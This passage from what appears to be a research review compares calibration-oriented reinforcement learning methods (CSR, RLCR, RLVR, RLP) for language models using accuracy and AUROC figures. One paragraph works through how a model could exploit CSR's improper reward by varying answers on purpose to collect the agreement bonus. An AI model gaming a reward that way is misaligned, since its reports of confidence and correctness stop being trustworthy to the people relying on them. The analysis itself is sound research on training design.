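| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.201, 0.743 | 0.206, 0.748 | 0.184, 0.675 | 0.130, 0.805 |

CSR had the best average on both measures for every model, and its average accuracy stayed within two points of RLVR's. On HotpotQA, however, the Llama model's accuracy was 27.0% with CSR, compared with 30.8% with RLVR.

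The reward may explain this drawback, because it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model's best answer to a type of question is right 30% of the time. At the final weight of 1.2, always giving that answer earns 2.2 when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, or 0.66 on average. Giving a different wrong answer every time earns 1.2. If the best answer is right 60% of the time, always giving it earns 1.32 on average, so complete agreement earns more. A model that fully maximised the CSR reward would therefore repeat one answer where it is probably right and vary its answers elsewhere. This would separate right answers from wrong ones, but it wouldn't make an answer given in 60% of samples 60% likely to be right. When Yu, Niu and colleagues trained a model on the agreement bonus alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%.

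### Confidence in answers and prediction of text

RLCR and CSR train a model's confidence in its own answers. Neither rewards the model for predicting how a stranger's email continues or which lottery a participant in an experiment chooses. A model could earn the maximum reward and still predict both as badly as before.

Reinforcement learning can reward the prediction of text directly. In *RLP* (2025), a model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary document. The reward is the log probability the model gives the true token after the thought, minus the log probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives the same token without a thought. A thought that raises the probability from 20% to 40% gets a reward of about 0.69. The method is used during pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a post-trained model could regain the base model's predictions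 this way.

A well-calibrated confidence report doesn't prove that old knowledge survived, either. Weight averaging and the Amazon researchers' round of SFT repair a finished model, but Damani and colleagues started RLCR from the base model, so RLCR's success can't show what knowledge remains after ordinary RLVR. As with that SFT, the model could also have learned during training to recognize when it tends to be right. The base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 on HotpotQA, so the model at least had to learn how to report its confidence.

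The ordinary RLVR model provides better evidence that information about a model's likely errors survives training. Its stated confidence was useless, but the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. The RLVR model had therefore kept information that it didn't state. On the six other datasets, the AUROC was only 0.60 for the token probabilities and 0.68 for RLCR's stated confidence. On those datasets, RLCR may have taught the model something new, or it may have drawn on knowledge that the RLVR model's token probabilities no longer reflected.
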